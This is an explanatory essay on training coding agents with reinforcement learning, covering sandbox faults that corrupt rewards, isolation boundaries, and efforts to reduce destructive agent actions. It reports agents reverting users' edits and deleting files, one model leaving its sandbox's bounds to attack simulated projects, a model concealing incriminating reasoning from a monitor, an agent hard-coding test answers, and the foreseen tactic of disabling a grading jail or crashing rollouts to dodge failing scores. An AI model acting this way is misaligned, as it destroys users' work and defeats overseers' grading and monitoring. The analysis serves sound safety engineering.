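Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is not a reliable fix. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 refusals, adding 100 harmless questions to keep the models from refusing everything. Harmful behaviour in later training fell markedly in two Qwen models but hardly changed in Llama. Learning to refuse dangerous questions also doesn't necessarily make a model careful with files.

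According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Codex, a coding agent, to run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI later noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. An unexpected edit can prevent the agent from finishing its task, and reverting it is a quick fix that destroys the user's work.

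OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a remedy. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent was working. The agent received a positive reward if it did not revert them. This adds one specific side effect to the objective, so the agent's reward now depends on whether it keeps the user's changes.

OpenAI then tested whether models preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, where 1 is best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same training method for that later model. OwnYourAI, a vendor's website that reproduces OpenAI's figures, gives 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Those two scores are second-hand, but the site's figures for the three earlier models match OpenAI's.

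The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because the models also differed in other ways. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added prompts telling the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user. The 2025 card doesn't give the number of test cases or a margin of error, so it's hard to tell whether the rise from 0.70 to 0.75 is more than noise. The test is also about a user's files, so an agent could score perfectly and still crash a kernel with a careless search.

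Progress has not been steady. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behaved destructively at a rate of 0.019 per cent in an internal simulation, compared with 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5. Both rates are small, but the newer model's is about six times the older model's. *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, published by 0dev on an anonymous website, claims that OpenAI responded to later file deletions partly with more reinforcement learning for safety. If that is right, OpenAI was still correcting this behaviour after release.

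The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. OpenAI gave its models office tasks in realistic applications, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, but each task could be completed safely. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. With those instructions, neither model took any. Instructions alone therefore eliminated the destructive actions this test could detect, at least for these models.

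OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. For each one, it kept the earlier conversation and had both models produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135 per cent) and 34 of Astra's (0.063 per cent) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. These figures also include problems such as leaked credentials and disabled monitoring, so they do not measure destruction alone.

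Astra's improvement may be partly an artefact of the test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI still found about 57 per cent fewer flags for Astra after removing the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, which partly addresses this concern. The monitor's reliance on the models' written reasoning is a harder problem, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

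To protect sandboxes, such training must carry over to new situations, because nobody can list every way to break one. The evidence that it does is mixed. Astra never attacked the planted flags that Sol went after in more than half of cases. OpenAI says it did not train on exercises like these, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. But the UK government's AI Security Institute ran Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 samples, including by attacking simulated open-source projects. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the first figure may overstate what it would do on a real network.

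Anthropic also reports improvement, but in less detail. Its summary for Claude Opus 4.8 describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" compared with Opus 4.7. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, explains "reckless" here as ignoring stated or common-sense safety limits while pursuing a user's goal. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model still sometimes takes such actions. Neither statement from Anthropic includes a rate that could be compared with OpenAI's.

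Alibaba's team also built training material after the ROME incident. It planted security traps in ordinary tasks. For example, a code-editing task could steer the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team then produced example solutions that avoided the traps, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In describing this material, the team reports no measurement of whether it worked.

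A sandbox operator could go further and subtract a penalty for damage from the reward. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising an agent's impact on its environment, measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. Part of that impact is easy to measure in a sandbox, because the writable layer holds every file the agent has changed. But repairing software often means installing packages and replacing libraries, so a flat penalty on change would also discourage useful work. It would also fail to cover a crashed kernel or a neighbouring sandbox starved of resources, since neither shows up in the agent's files. OpenAI's method avoids discouraging useful work by rewarding one narrow result, but it covers only that result.

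A model learns from such a penalty only through rollouts in which it, or another model imitating it, does the damage or comes close to doing it. Early versions of the model will therefore run commands as root before they have learnt what to leave alone.

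## What does a broken sandbox do to the reward?

When a sandbox breaks, the trainer often records a score anyway. If the agent wrote a correct fix but the tests could not run properly, it gets a false zero, a failing score caused by the environment rather than the agent's work. Training then discourages the actions that produced the fix. With group scoring, the error also changes the credit given to every other attempt at the same task.

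### How one false zero spreads through a group

GRPO divides each attempt's distance from its group's average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write the result, called the advantage, as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes a rollout's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

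Suppose eight agents attempt a task and four pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Now suppose a disk fills while the tests are running on one of the four correct fixes, and the trainer records a zero for it. The mean drops to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.48. The correct fix now gets an advantage of −0.77, as do the four real failures, which should have received −1. The other three passes rise to +1.29.

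If the trainer notices the fault and discards the rollout, it scores the remaining seven as a smaller group.

| Advantage of | Correct scores | One false zero | Rollout discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected rollout | +1.00 | −0.77 | Not used |
| Each other pass | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Each real failure | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.87 |

Discarding the faulty rollout stops training from penalizing a correct fix, but it doesn't restore the original values, because the group has lost a pass. The trainer has to discard the rollout before it calculates the mean. If it calculates the advantages first and then ignores the faulty rollout, the other seven keep the distorted values in the middle column.

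The harm from a sandbox fault depends on how the other attempts in the group scored. Pu and colleagues show that when k of n attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(n − k)). A single pass among eight attempts therefore has an advantage of +2.65. If a fault causes that pass to be scored zero, all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from a task it had solved.

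The opposite case is worse. When all eight attempts are correct, the group should have no effect on the model, since there is nothing to choose between them. One false zero gives the unlucky attempt an advantage of −2.65, and the whole update from that group is then noise. This becomes more likely as training succeeds. In the main run by Pu and colleagues, which used groups of 32, the average training reward rose above 0.99, so most groups passed completely. A false zero in such a group has an advantage of −5.57. If 2 per cent of correct attempts were wrongly failed at random, about 48 per cent of all-correct groups of 32 would contain at least one. (The 2 per cent is only an illustration, since Pu and colleagues didn't measure their own rate.)

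### How often do sandboxes corrupt scores?

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives the clearest figures. While training the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, the team had frequent crashes and slow progress. They first blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that roughly 16 per cent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox and not by the model. In the worst cases, one fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps. The agent kept issuing commands without seeing any output, and the trainer scored the rollout as if the agent had seen it.

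The team describes two main causes. The first was a lack of disk space. Training downloaded many large images at once, which pushed disk use to about 95 per cent at peak times. The machines then deleted old files almost continuously to make room, and sandboxes became slow enough to time out. These timeouts invalidated 6 to 7 per cent of all rollouts. The team changed its image manager to remove images early if training was unlikely to need them again soon. Disk use then fell to about 60 per cent, and timeouts invalidated less than 1 per cent of rollouts.

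The second cause was a bug in the team's framework. When it started a remote sandbox, it set variables that could override the system's settings, so some test programs read the wrong values. This corrupted the verdict on another 6 to 7 per cent of samples, and the fix reduced that to below 1 per cent as well. The team describes these rewards as flipped, so some may have been false passes rather than false zeros.

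Overall, the error rate fell from roughly 16 per cent to below 2 per cent, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team doesn't give the size of the audit. It also doesn't compare otherwise identical runs with and without the fixes, so other changes may have contributed. Ordinary agent behaviour was enough to fill these disks.

KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses a different algorithm, PPO, in which a second network, the critic, predicts how well a rollout will do. Giving a correct attempt a false zero doesn't directly change the advantages of other attempts at the task. But it still lowers that attempt's own advantage, and it trains the critic to predict scores that are too low for similar attempts.

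When preparing training data, the team also deliberately introduces missing dependencies, commands that fail temporarily and truncated output, so that the model learns to keep diagnosing a problem. An agent can learn from a fault it can see and work around, provided the final verdict is still right.

Faults are more likely in long tasks. In *ClawGym II*, a paper on training general office and coding agents, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that delays and failures accumulate over many steps and can invalidate a whole rollout. If each step had a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault, about 18 per cent of 200-step rollouts would have at least one.

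While training Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories of environment code. In 49 repositories, they fixed failures that ended sessions, such as server stalls and processes killed for using too much memory. In 34, they fixed wrong grading or broken tasks, including swapped arguments and incorrect reference answers. In 23, they fixed problems such as blocking honest work or hiding results from the agent, and in 11, they fixed faults in graders that were themselves language models. One repository can appear in several groups. Such faults were widespread, but Zarov and colleagues did not count the affected rollouts, so a repository with a fix may have spoiled one session or thousands.

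Zarov and colleagues distinguish a lost session from a false zero. A trainer can retry or drop a session when it detects the loss, but it treats a false zero as a real result. They add that false zeros occur more often with some kinds of behaviour than with others.

This can reverse what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful agents run the full test suite before submitting and solve 60 per cent of tasks, while hasty ones skip it and solve 55 per cent. Running the suite takes more memory, so the platform wrongly kills 10 per cent of the careful attempts and 1 per cent of the hasty ones. The recorded pass rates are 54 and 54.5 per cent, so training slightly favours haste. More rollouts would not correct this, because the platform would still kill careful attempts more often.

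Pu and colleagues report the largest effect on a finished model. They trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write Python to operate simulated everyday applications. Training runs levelled off at about 47 per cent of tasks completed before they stabilised the servers, and comparable runs reached 73 to 74 per cent afterwards. This gap is larger than the effect of any single change they tested to the training method, the biggest of which lowered the score by 17.4 points. But stabilisation also included memory limits, better isolation and automatic repair, and Pu and colleagues can't separate the benefit of fewer false zeros from the benefit of fewer lost episodes.

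### Should a crash score zero?

Operators use different rules for rollouts that end without a proper verdict. In their AppWorld runs, Pu and colleagues give a zero when the agent caused the failure, for example by writing an infinite loop or running out of memory. If the server reports a fault of its own, the trainer drops the rollout before scoring the group. Amazon's trainer retries failures that it recognises as infrastructure faults, and if the retries produce no verdict, it samples a new attempt. Yan and colleagues still give zero for failed tests and for patches that can't be applied. Song and colleagues remove branches of a rollout's recorded conversation that arose from things like fault handling rather than the main task.

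For software repair, Pu and colleagues used a harsher rule. A crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that would not apply scored −0.2, while a wrong patch scored 0. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn this small penalty into a large one. Their repair groups had 16 attempts. If 15 submit wrong patches and one crashes, the crash gets an advantage of −3.87 and each wrong patch gets +0.26. A penalty of −0.02 would give the same advantages. If the platform caused the crash, training would strongly discourage an attempt that may have been fine and mildly encourage 15 that failed. Pu and colleagues don't say whether they removed platform faults from the repair runs before applying the penalty.

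Dropping every crashed rollout avoids training on such noise, but it lets agents escape a failing grade by crashing. Although a dropped rollout gets no positive credit, dropping rollouts that would have failed raises the pass rate among those that remain. If an agent that passes half its tasks learns to crash in half of the cases where it would have failed, then of every 100 rollouts 50 pass, 25 fail and 25 are dropped. Its measured pass rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although it solves no more tasks than before.

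Zarov and colleagues considered running submitted programs in a jail (a restricted area inside the sandbox) and raising an error whenever the jail failed to start. They rejected this design because an agent with root access could have disabled the jail and turned every grade into an error, which would have ended the session without a score. Their system now notes a failed jail in the result and continues grading. They present disabling the jail as a risk they foresaw and do not report an agent doing it.

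Retrying is the best of these rules when the fault occurs during grading. The patch already exists, so a second sandbox can test it, and a successful retry restores the original advantage of +1. A crash during the rollout is harder to repair, because a new attempt will take a different course. Retrying also leaves a smaller loophole. If a patch reliably makes the grading sandbox fail in a way that looks like an infrastructure fault, the trainer will eventually stop retrying and sample another attempt, so the bad patch won't receive a zero. An operator could close this loophole by scoring a patch zero after it has broken several healthy sandboxes in a row.

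### Whose fault was the crash?

The timing of a failure often shows whether the agent caused it. An agent can't have broken a sandbox that never started. In one group of Amazon's training runs, Yan and colleagues counted 40,039 warnings of sandbox failures. All but two were about sandboxes that the cluster had failed to create or that had not become ready in time. A trainer can safely retry after these startup failures.

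If a sandbox fails after the agent has started work, the operator can check what else failed. If 20 sandboxes on one host stop within the same second, at least 19 of the agents probably didn't cause it. Memory records can identify the process that used too much memory. Pu and colleagues use this test in AppWorld. Their trainer drops an episode if the system killed its worker program because another episode had taken the memory, and gives a zero if the episode's own memory use was the cause.

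This evidence must come from outside the sandbox, because an agent with root access can alter what's inside it. Zarov and colleagues trust only gVisor's kernel and the servers and services outside the sandbox. They also keep a log of every tool call in a place the agent can't reach, so an investigator can at least see the last commands before a crash.

Even complete logs don't resolve every case. When a DeepSeek agent's text search crashed a kernel, the search was careless, but the kernel had a bug that no search should have been able to trigger. A reward of zero would discourage searching the entire filesystem, which is a poor habit anyway. But any other rollouts that crashed with the kernel were not at fault and should be dropped or retried. The trainer therefore has to judge each affected rollout separately. The rule used by Pu and colleagues classifies corruption that spreads between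 episodes as a platform fault, but doesn't specify what happens to the episode that started it.

Pu and colleagues call their method a heuristic and "not a proof". If a fault caused by the agent is attributed to the server, the trainer drops the rollout and the group looks better than it was. If a server fault is attributed to the agent, the rollout wrongly scores zero. They did not record how many rollouts they dropped, so nobody can tell how much either error affected their results. They suggest repeating the training with every dropped rollout scored as a failure, which would put an upper limit on the effect of dropping them. A simpler precaution would be to track the share of dropped rollouts during training. If that share rises as the model learns, or is much higher on tasks the model usually fails, the agent may have found a way to avoid failing scores by getting its rollouts dropped.

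Some platform faults don't cause a crash, so none of these rules would catch them. An early version of Amazon's editing tool read only the first 2,000 lines of a file. When the engineers reproduced the fault, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines in total. In the rollout's record, that would look like an agent destroying its own code. Another version of execd could report a failed command as successful, and did so in all 200 attempts of a test designed to trigger the fault. That version ran in production, but the records don't show how often agents received a false report of success. An agent misled this way might submit broken work and get a zero that appeared to be its own fault.

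### Why test the work in a separate sandbox?

A separate grading sandbox keeps the agent's damage away from the tests. It also lets the operator restore the official tests, hide them from the agent until it has finished, and repeat the grading if something goes wrong.

Grading in a separate sandbox protects the score only if the trainer transfers the agent's work correctly. Some task images contain edits that their makers never committed to the repository. The trainer can mistake these for the agent's changes and include them in the patch, which then fails to apply because the grading sandbox already contains those edits. Amazon's grader now removes the image's own edits and tries again. In a validation run of 640 gradings, it did this 165 times, all on six of the 23 tasks. At least 69 of those patches then passed and would have wrongly scored zero without the second try.

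Separation is also a poor fit for tasks where the result is more than a patch. Song and colleagues train agents on tasks such as producing documents and configuring systems, and their system grades the final state of the workspace. A grader could copy finished documents elsewhere quite easily, but a running service or a set of installed packages would be harder to move, and the copy might leave out something the work depends on.

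A clean grading sandbox also doesn't prevent an agent from submitting code that cheats. Zarov and colleagues point out that isolation limits what a program can do while it runs, but not what it contains. In one of their tasks, an agent that had to write a C compiler used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the public test programs and stored them in a table. The table scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt, and a fresh grading sandbox would not have blocked it.

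### The same patch under different conditions

Even a clean sandbox with the right tests can give the wrong verdict. Yan and colleagues graded each of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified twice under 16 combinations of eight conditions, including memory, time zone and the seed that Python uses to order some data. The verdict was wrong for 15 patches, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Another two tasks had unreliable tests, and two more failed consistently because of problems with their images.

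In SWE-bench Verified, a carefully checked collection, 15 of the 500 tasks (3 per cent) were condition-dependent. In SWE-Gym, a larger set of training tasks, the same team found 115 out of 2,401 (4.8 per cent).

The effect on training depends on whether conditions vary between attempts. If every grading sandbox blocks a connection that the tests need, all eight attempts fail and every advantage is zero. This wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing false. But if only one agent makes the tests pass without the connection, for instance by replacing the code that contacts the server, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces the trick. When conditions vary, as they might on crowded hosts, equally good patches in the same group can get different scores, and the model is trained as if the difference reflected their quality.

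Amazon now checks each task before training. Under the same conditions as training, the reference patch has to pass twice and an empty patch has to fail twice. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. The check found two Django tasks whose official tests accepted an empty patch. One earlier group of training runs had included both tasks, and when the team regraded the passes on them with corrected or stricter tests, between 19 and 23 per cent were wrong. False passes reward work that doesn't solve the problem, although these made up less than 0.4 per cent of all the scores in those runs.

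A sandbox's real conditions may also differ from its declared ones. Six of Amazon's sandboxes were labeled as blocking outgoing traffic, but all six could reach the internet because the software that added the label had not installed the block. The grading sandbox now checks its actual network access, memory, processor limits and other settings before any tests start. In 7,514 stored readings, this check found 116 cases, from 85 sandboxes, in which the memory limit was 8 GiB instead of 16 GiB, or the reverse.

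It is less certain that these checks produce a better model. Yan and colleagues compared six pairs of training runs, using a design fixed in advance. One run in each pair used the task check together with reused grading sandboxes and access tokens. Those runs solved 46.1 per cent of held-out tasks, against 48.4 per cent for the others, a difference of 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 4.2). The checks probably did not cause the drop by themselves, because the same runs also waited longer for grading sandboxes and trained on three fewer tasks. The task check also had little to improve, since the tasks it excluded supplied only 2.5 per cent of the scores in the unchecked runs. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to a platform like KAT-Coder's before its repairs, where about one rollout in six contained a sandbox fault.

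## Which barriers stop which kinds of damage?

How far damage spreads beyond the sandbox depends mainly on which kernel runs the agent's commands and which disk holds its files. An operator can give an agent anything from a private directory on a shared machine to a full virtual machine.

To compare these options, suppose an agent with root access runs two commands. The first changes the contents of a disk by overwriting /bin/bash, the shell program. The second makes the kernel run faulty code by searching every file on the system until it reaches /proc/kpagecgroup, the file that exposed the kernel bug at DeepSeek.

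### Private directories and containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary lighter than a container. The system gives each agent a terminal session with its own mount namespace, a private record of which directories appear where. It then bind-mounts some of the machine's system directories, such as /dev, into the agent's own directory, which makes the existing files appear there without copying them. After copying in the project and its Python packages, it runs chroot, a Linux command that makes the agent's directory the top of the file tree, so that ordinary paths no longer lead outside it.

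An agent that overwrites bash affects only itself if its sandbox has its own copy, but if bash comes from a writable bind mount, the agent changes the machine's only copy. Yuan and colleagues don't specify how their sandboxes get bash, but they bind-mount one shared Python installation into every sandbox. If agents can write to that installation, one of them could break Python for all the others.

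Chroot does not stop the search from crashing the machine if the sandbox includes /proc, which many programs need. The search reads from the kernel that every agent on the machine shares, so the crash stops them all. An agent with full root privileges can also usually break out of chroot. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary is lighter than a container's and less suitable for untrusted or malicious code.

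A container shares the host's kernel but normally has its own process list and network settings, and the kernel can limit its memory and processor time. The overwritten bash stays in the sandbox's writable layer, but the search still crashes the shared kernel and stops every container on it.

### gVisor

gVisor's documentation describes the path of a system call. A component called the platform intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry, which is gVisor's own kernel. The Sentry does the work itself, including managing memory and signals, and does not pass the call through to the host's kernel. If the work involves a file outside the sandbox, the Sentry turns to the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more access.

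Edera, a company with a competing product, says that by default the Gofer now passes the Sentry a file descriptor (a handle to a file or directory), and the Sentry makes the file requests itself. This saves time, and the agent's program still can't choose which requests reach the host.

When the agent overwrites bash, the change stays in that sandbox's files, as in a container. Unlike in a container, the search doesn't run the host's faulty code, because it reads a version of /proc that the Sentry generates. The file that triggers the fault may not even exist there, since Tan and colleagues found several /proc entries missing from gVisor. If some other command crashed the Sentry, the host would lose one process, and with it one sandbox.

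The host's kernel is still partly exposed, because the Sentry needs some of its services. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a second line of defence that restricts the Sentry to a smaller, safer set of host calls. A kernel bug in one of those calls could still crash the machine.

### Virtual machines

In a microVM, the agent's program sends its system calls to a guest kernel that serves only that sandbox. The processor's virtualisation features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. The guest kernel handles most operations without the host. When it needs the disk or the network, it goes through the host using virtual devices provided by Firecracker, the program that runs the microVM.

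To overwrite bash, the guest kernel finds the numbered disk blocks that hold the file and requests a write to them. Firecracker writes the data to the storage behind the virtual disk without interpreting the guest's files or directories. The search crashes the guest kernel and ends the rollout, but other sandboxes keep running because they don't use that kernel.

An agent could still affect the host through a flaw in Firecracker or in the host's own virtualisation code. Firecracker is small, at about 50,000 lines of code, partly because it leaves out devices such as USB, video and audio. AWS argues that having fewer devices leaves an attacker less to exploit, and that writing the code in Rust prevents many memory errors. Firecracker's virtual devices also limit disk and network traffic, so a guest can't use them to take unlimited processor time from the host.

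A full virtual machine handles both commands the same way. DeepSeek uses QEMU, a much older and larger program than Firecracker, to run systems such as Android. A full virtual machine can run software that a microVM can't, but it isn't necessarily a stronger barrier, because emulating more hardware exposes more of the host's code to the guest. Huang and colleagues give the two the same isolation rating.

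DeepSeek's containers run inside QEMU virtual machines. The search would crash the guest kernel and stop every container that shares it, but the physical machine and any other virtual machines on it would keep running.

Huang and colleagues do not say how many containers run in each virtual machine, but the guest in their tests had 192 hardware threads and 512 GB of memory, enough for hundreds of containers. They say that "user isolation" limits how far a kernel fault can spread but reduces the number of sandboxes that fit on a machine. They do not explain how this isolation works, but it presumably means that different users' sandboxes don't share a guest kernel.

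### Which damage stays inside?

In the table, "contained" means other sandboxes keep working. The agent can still ruin its own rollout under every boundary. The entries are inferences from how each boundary works, not results from a test that triggered the same failures under all of them.

| Damage | Private directory | Container | gVisor | Containers sharing a virtual machine | MicroVM or full virtual machine |
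|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten system program | Contained only if the agent has its own copy | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| Kernel crash | Not contained; the machine stops | Not contained; the machine stops | Contained, unless the fault reaches the host's kernel | Not contained within that virtual machine; others continue | Contained |
| Corruption of a shared filesystem | Not contained | Not contained | Probably contained | Not contained within that virtual machine | Contained if the sandbox has its own virtual disk |
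| Full disk | Not contained without a quota | Not contained without a quota | Not contained without a quota | Not contained within that virtual machine without a quota | Limited to the virtual disk's size, but the host can still run out |

Reusing a sandbox weakens the protection in the first row. DeepSeek's service for short jobs runs them in existing containers and cleans up afterwards on a "best-effort" basis. If the cleanup misses an overwritten program, the next job inherits it.

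Filesystem corruption spreads when agents can send requests to a filesystem that others use. A file swap corrupted DeepSeek's XFS filesystem, and a container passes that kind of request to the shared kernel. In a microVM, the request would go to the guest kernel, which manages a filesystem that only that sandbox uses. The swap would also fail there, because DeepSeek's microVMs use ext4. If the agent corrupted ext4 some other way, the host would only be storing damaged data for one sandbox.

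An operator can lose this advantage by giving virtual machines direct access to a host directory, for example through virtio-fs. DeepSeek's version of Firecracker doesn't support virtio-fs, so the company gives each microVM block devices instead.

gVisor would probably also stop the XFS request, because the Sentry decides how to answer it. One of Tencent's fixes makes gVisor reply "not supported" to a related group of requests, which let two files share the same stored data. Tan and colleagues don't report testing the swap itself.

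No boundary in the table fully protects against a full disk. A virtual disk has a maximum size, but an operator may assign sandboxes more space in total than the host has. Protection then depends on storage limits as well as on the boundary.

### How many rollouts does a separate kernel save?

A simple calculation shows why the second row matters most at large scale:

expected rollouts lost per day = sandboxes per day × probability that a sandbox crashes its kernel × sandboxes sharing that kernel.

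If 3 million sandboxes run each day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing its kernel, there will be three crashes a day on average. Those crashes lose 3,000 rollouts if 1,000 sandboxes share each kernel, but only three if every sandbox has its own.

The 3 million sandboxes are DeepSeek's count for one unit of its platform, and the other two inputs are assumptions. The assumption of 1,000 sandboxes is plausible because one DeepSeek machine peaked at 1,048 containers in a one-day sample, though several guest kernels may have shared that load. The 3,000 is not an estimate of DeepSeek's actual losses, because the 3 million include microVMs, which have their own kernels, and some sandboxes that did not run rollouts.

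There is less evidence for the crash probability. Amazon's incomplete list of problems includes no kernel crash caused by an agent in about 1.2 million rollout sandboxes. If none occurred, the true rate is probably below 2.5 per million (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). But Amazon's agents were fixing bugs in Python projects, and agents that practise attacking software would probably crash kernels more often.

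The losses would also vary from day to day. If crashes happen independently and average three a day, about one day in 20 would have none and one in 30 would have seven or more. Each crash would stop 1,000 sandboxes at once. If those sandboxes belonged to different GRPO groups and the trainer scored them all as zero, a single careless search could distort hundreds of groups.

Crashes may not be independent, however. Agents in a training run share a model, so a behavior the model learns can appear in thousands of rollouts within hours. Suppose searching from the root directory becomes common enough to crash one sandbox in 10,000 before the operator fixes the kernel. The operator would then lose 300,000 rollouts in a day, a tenth of the total, if 1,000 sandboxes shared each kernel, but only 300 if each sandbox had its own.

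As a compromise, operators can run 50 containers in each virtual machine. Under the original assumptions, this cuts the expected loss by 95 per cent, to 150 rollouts a day, with far fewer guest kernels than one per sandbox.

### Does gVisor change the test results?

A separate kernel is useful for training only if projects behave normally on it. gVisor is a particular concern because it reimplements Linux's system calls and can get details wrong. Tencent compared it with runc, the program that normally starts containers, in 74,379 paired runs from ten collections of coding tasks. Tan and colleagues report the share of tests that passed in ordinary containers and in gVisor before and after their fixes. The table gives their results for the four largest collections and overall.

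| Collection | Paired runs | Ordinary containers | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| All ten collections | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

Before the fixes, gVisor had about 1,190 fewer passes than ordinary containers. Most of the failures came from a few repositories, so one repair could fix hundreds of cases. Tencent's engineers used AI coding agents to compare logs and source code and propose causes, which people then reviewed. More than ten of the resulting fixes are now part of gVisor. One corrected a fault that had made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, waste 96.6 per cent of a processor core in each agent's container.

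The final totals are almost equal, but individual tasks can still get different verdicts. The published rates imply that gVisor still had about 65 fewer passes on Multi-SWE-RL and 23 fewer on SWE-smith, offset in the total by about 94 more on SWE-rebench. Tan and colleagues retried cases in the core collections to rule out one-off failures, but they don't report how many tasks still had different verdicts after the fixes, which would be more useful to a trainer than the average.

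gVisor is not the underlying cause of some of the remaining differences. One Android project often failed under gVisor because one part of its build deleted files while another was still writing them. The project also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor handles system calls more slowly, which makes this kind of timing problem more likely. Inconsistent failures like this distort training more than a missing feature that makes every attempt fail.

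Tencent's results are good evidence that gVisor can run ordinary coding tasks at scale. But they come from a company that had already chosen gVisor, and gVisor's own site published them. The paired runs also covered only test results and did not include deliberate kernel crashes or escape attempts.

### Why do some operators still share a kernel?

Hardware is one reason not to give each sandbox its own microVM. Yan and colleagues explain that this needs either bare metal (a physical machine without a cloud provider's virtualisation layer) or nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Amazon runs its sandboxes on rented cloud machines. Tencent gives a similar reason for preferring gVisor, which works inside ordinary virtual machines.

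Nested virtualisation can get around this obstacle. Amazon's engineers used it to run a microVM system on 42 machines when they compared sandbox managers, although Tan and colleagues claim that microVMs "must run on bare-metal hosts". The engineers had only two bare-metal machines available, so they couldn't measure how much the nesting slowed the system down.

Amazon had a different objection to gVisor, which only partly supports the Linux packet filter that Sandman uses to control outgoing traffic. Switching would have meant redesigning a protection that already worked. Yan and colleagues have not measured how much gVisor would slow Sandman down, so their choice is weak evidence about whether it would be too slow.

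Yan and colleagues claim no protection against a malicious tenant on the same machine. They report that their sandbox has no read-only root filesystem and no seccomp profile, which is a filter on the kinds of system call a program may make. The containers do run without "privileged" status, which would give them broad control over the host, and those with network guards can't create raw network packets.

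A seccomp profile, which filters system calls, would be a sensible addition, but it would not have prevented the crash caused by DeepSeek's text search. The search opened and read a file, which almost every program must be allowed to do. A profile is more useful against unusual system calls, which an agent might try in a hacking exercise.

Sharing also allows very light sandboxes, which can save a lot of storage and time. Yuan and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to train agents without needing permission to run containers or a separate container server. They store compressed Python environments of about 100 MB each, which tasks share where possible, instead of an image for each task. For SWE-smith, this took 13.5 GB instead of 295 GB, or about 5 per cent of the space. For SWE-bench Verified, where tasks share less, it took 89 GB instead of 605 GB, or 15 per cent.

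The 5 per cent figure may overstate the storage saving. The comparison lists SWE-smith as 50,000 tasks, but the researchers kept only the roughly 20,000 that worked with the default installation commands. Any overstatement is probably small, since SWE-smith has 128 repositories and one environment for each would take up nearly all of the 13.5 GB.

When training the smallest model, MiniSandbox took an average of 23.6 seconds to prepare a sandbox, compared with 88.9 seconds for a container. Both systems ran 128 sandboxes in parallel, and the researchers limited MiniSandbox to the same 32 processor cores as the container server. Models trained with the two systems had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified.

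| Model | Containers: before and after reinforcement learning | MiniSandbox: before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 5.2 → 8.6 | 5.8 → 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 7.8 → 12.4 | 7.0 → 11.8 |
| SWE-Agent-7B | 13.4 → 16.4 | 13.4 → 16.8 |

The gains differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Yuan and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so small differences between the systems could have gone unnoticed. But there is no sign that the lighter boundary made training worse. They tested all the final models in ordinary containers, which makes the comparison fairer.

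MiniSandbox needed enough disk capacity to keep its speed advantage over containers. With 256 sandboxes on one machine, its preparation took 116 seconds, almost as long as the 124 seconds for containers, and its complete rollouts were slower (551 seconds against 431 for containers). Spreading the same number of sandboxes over two machines cut MiniSandbox's preparation time to 21 seconds.

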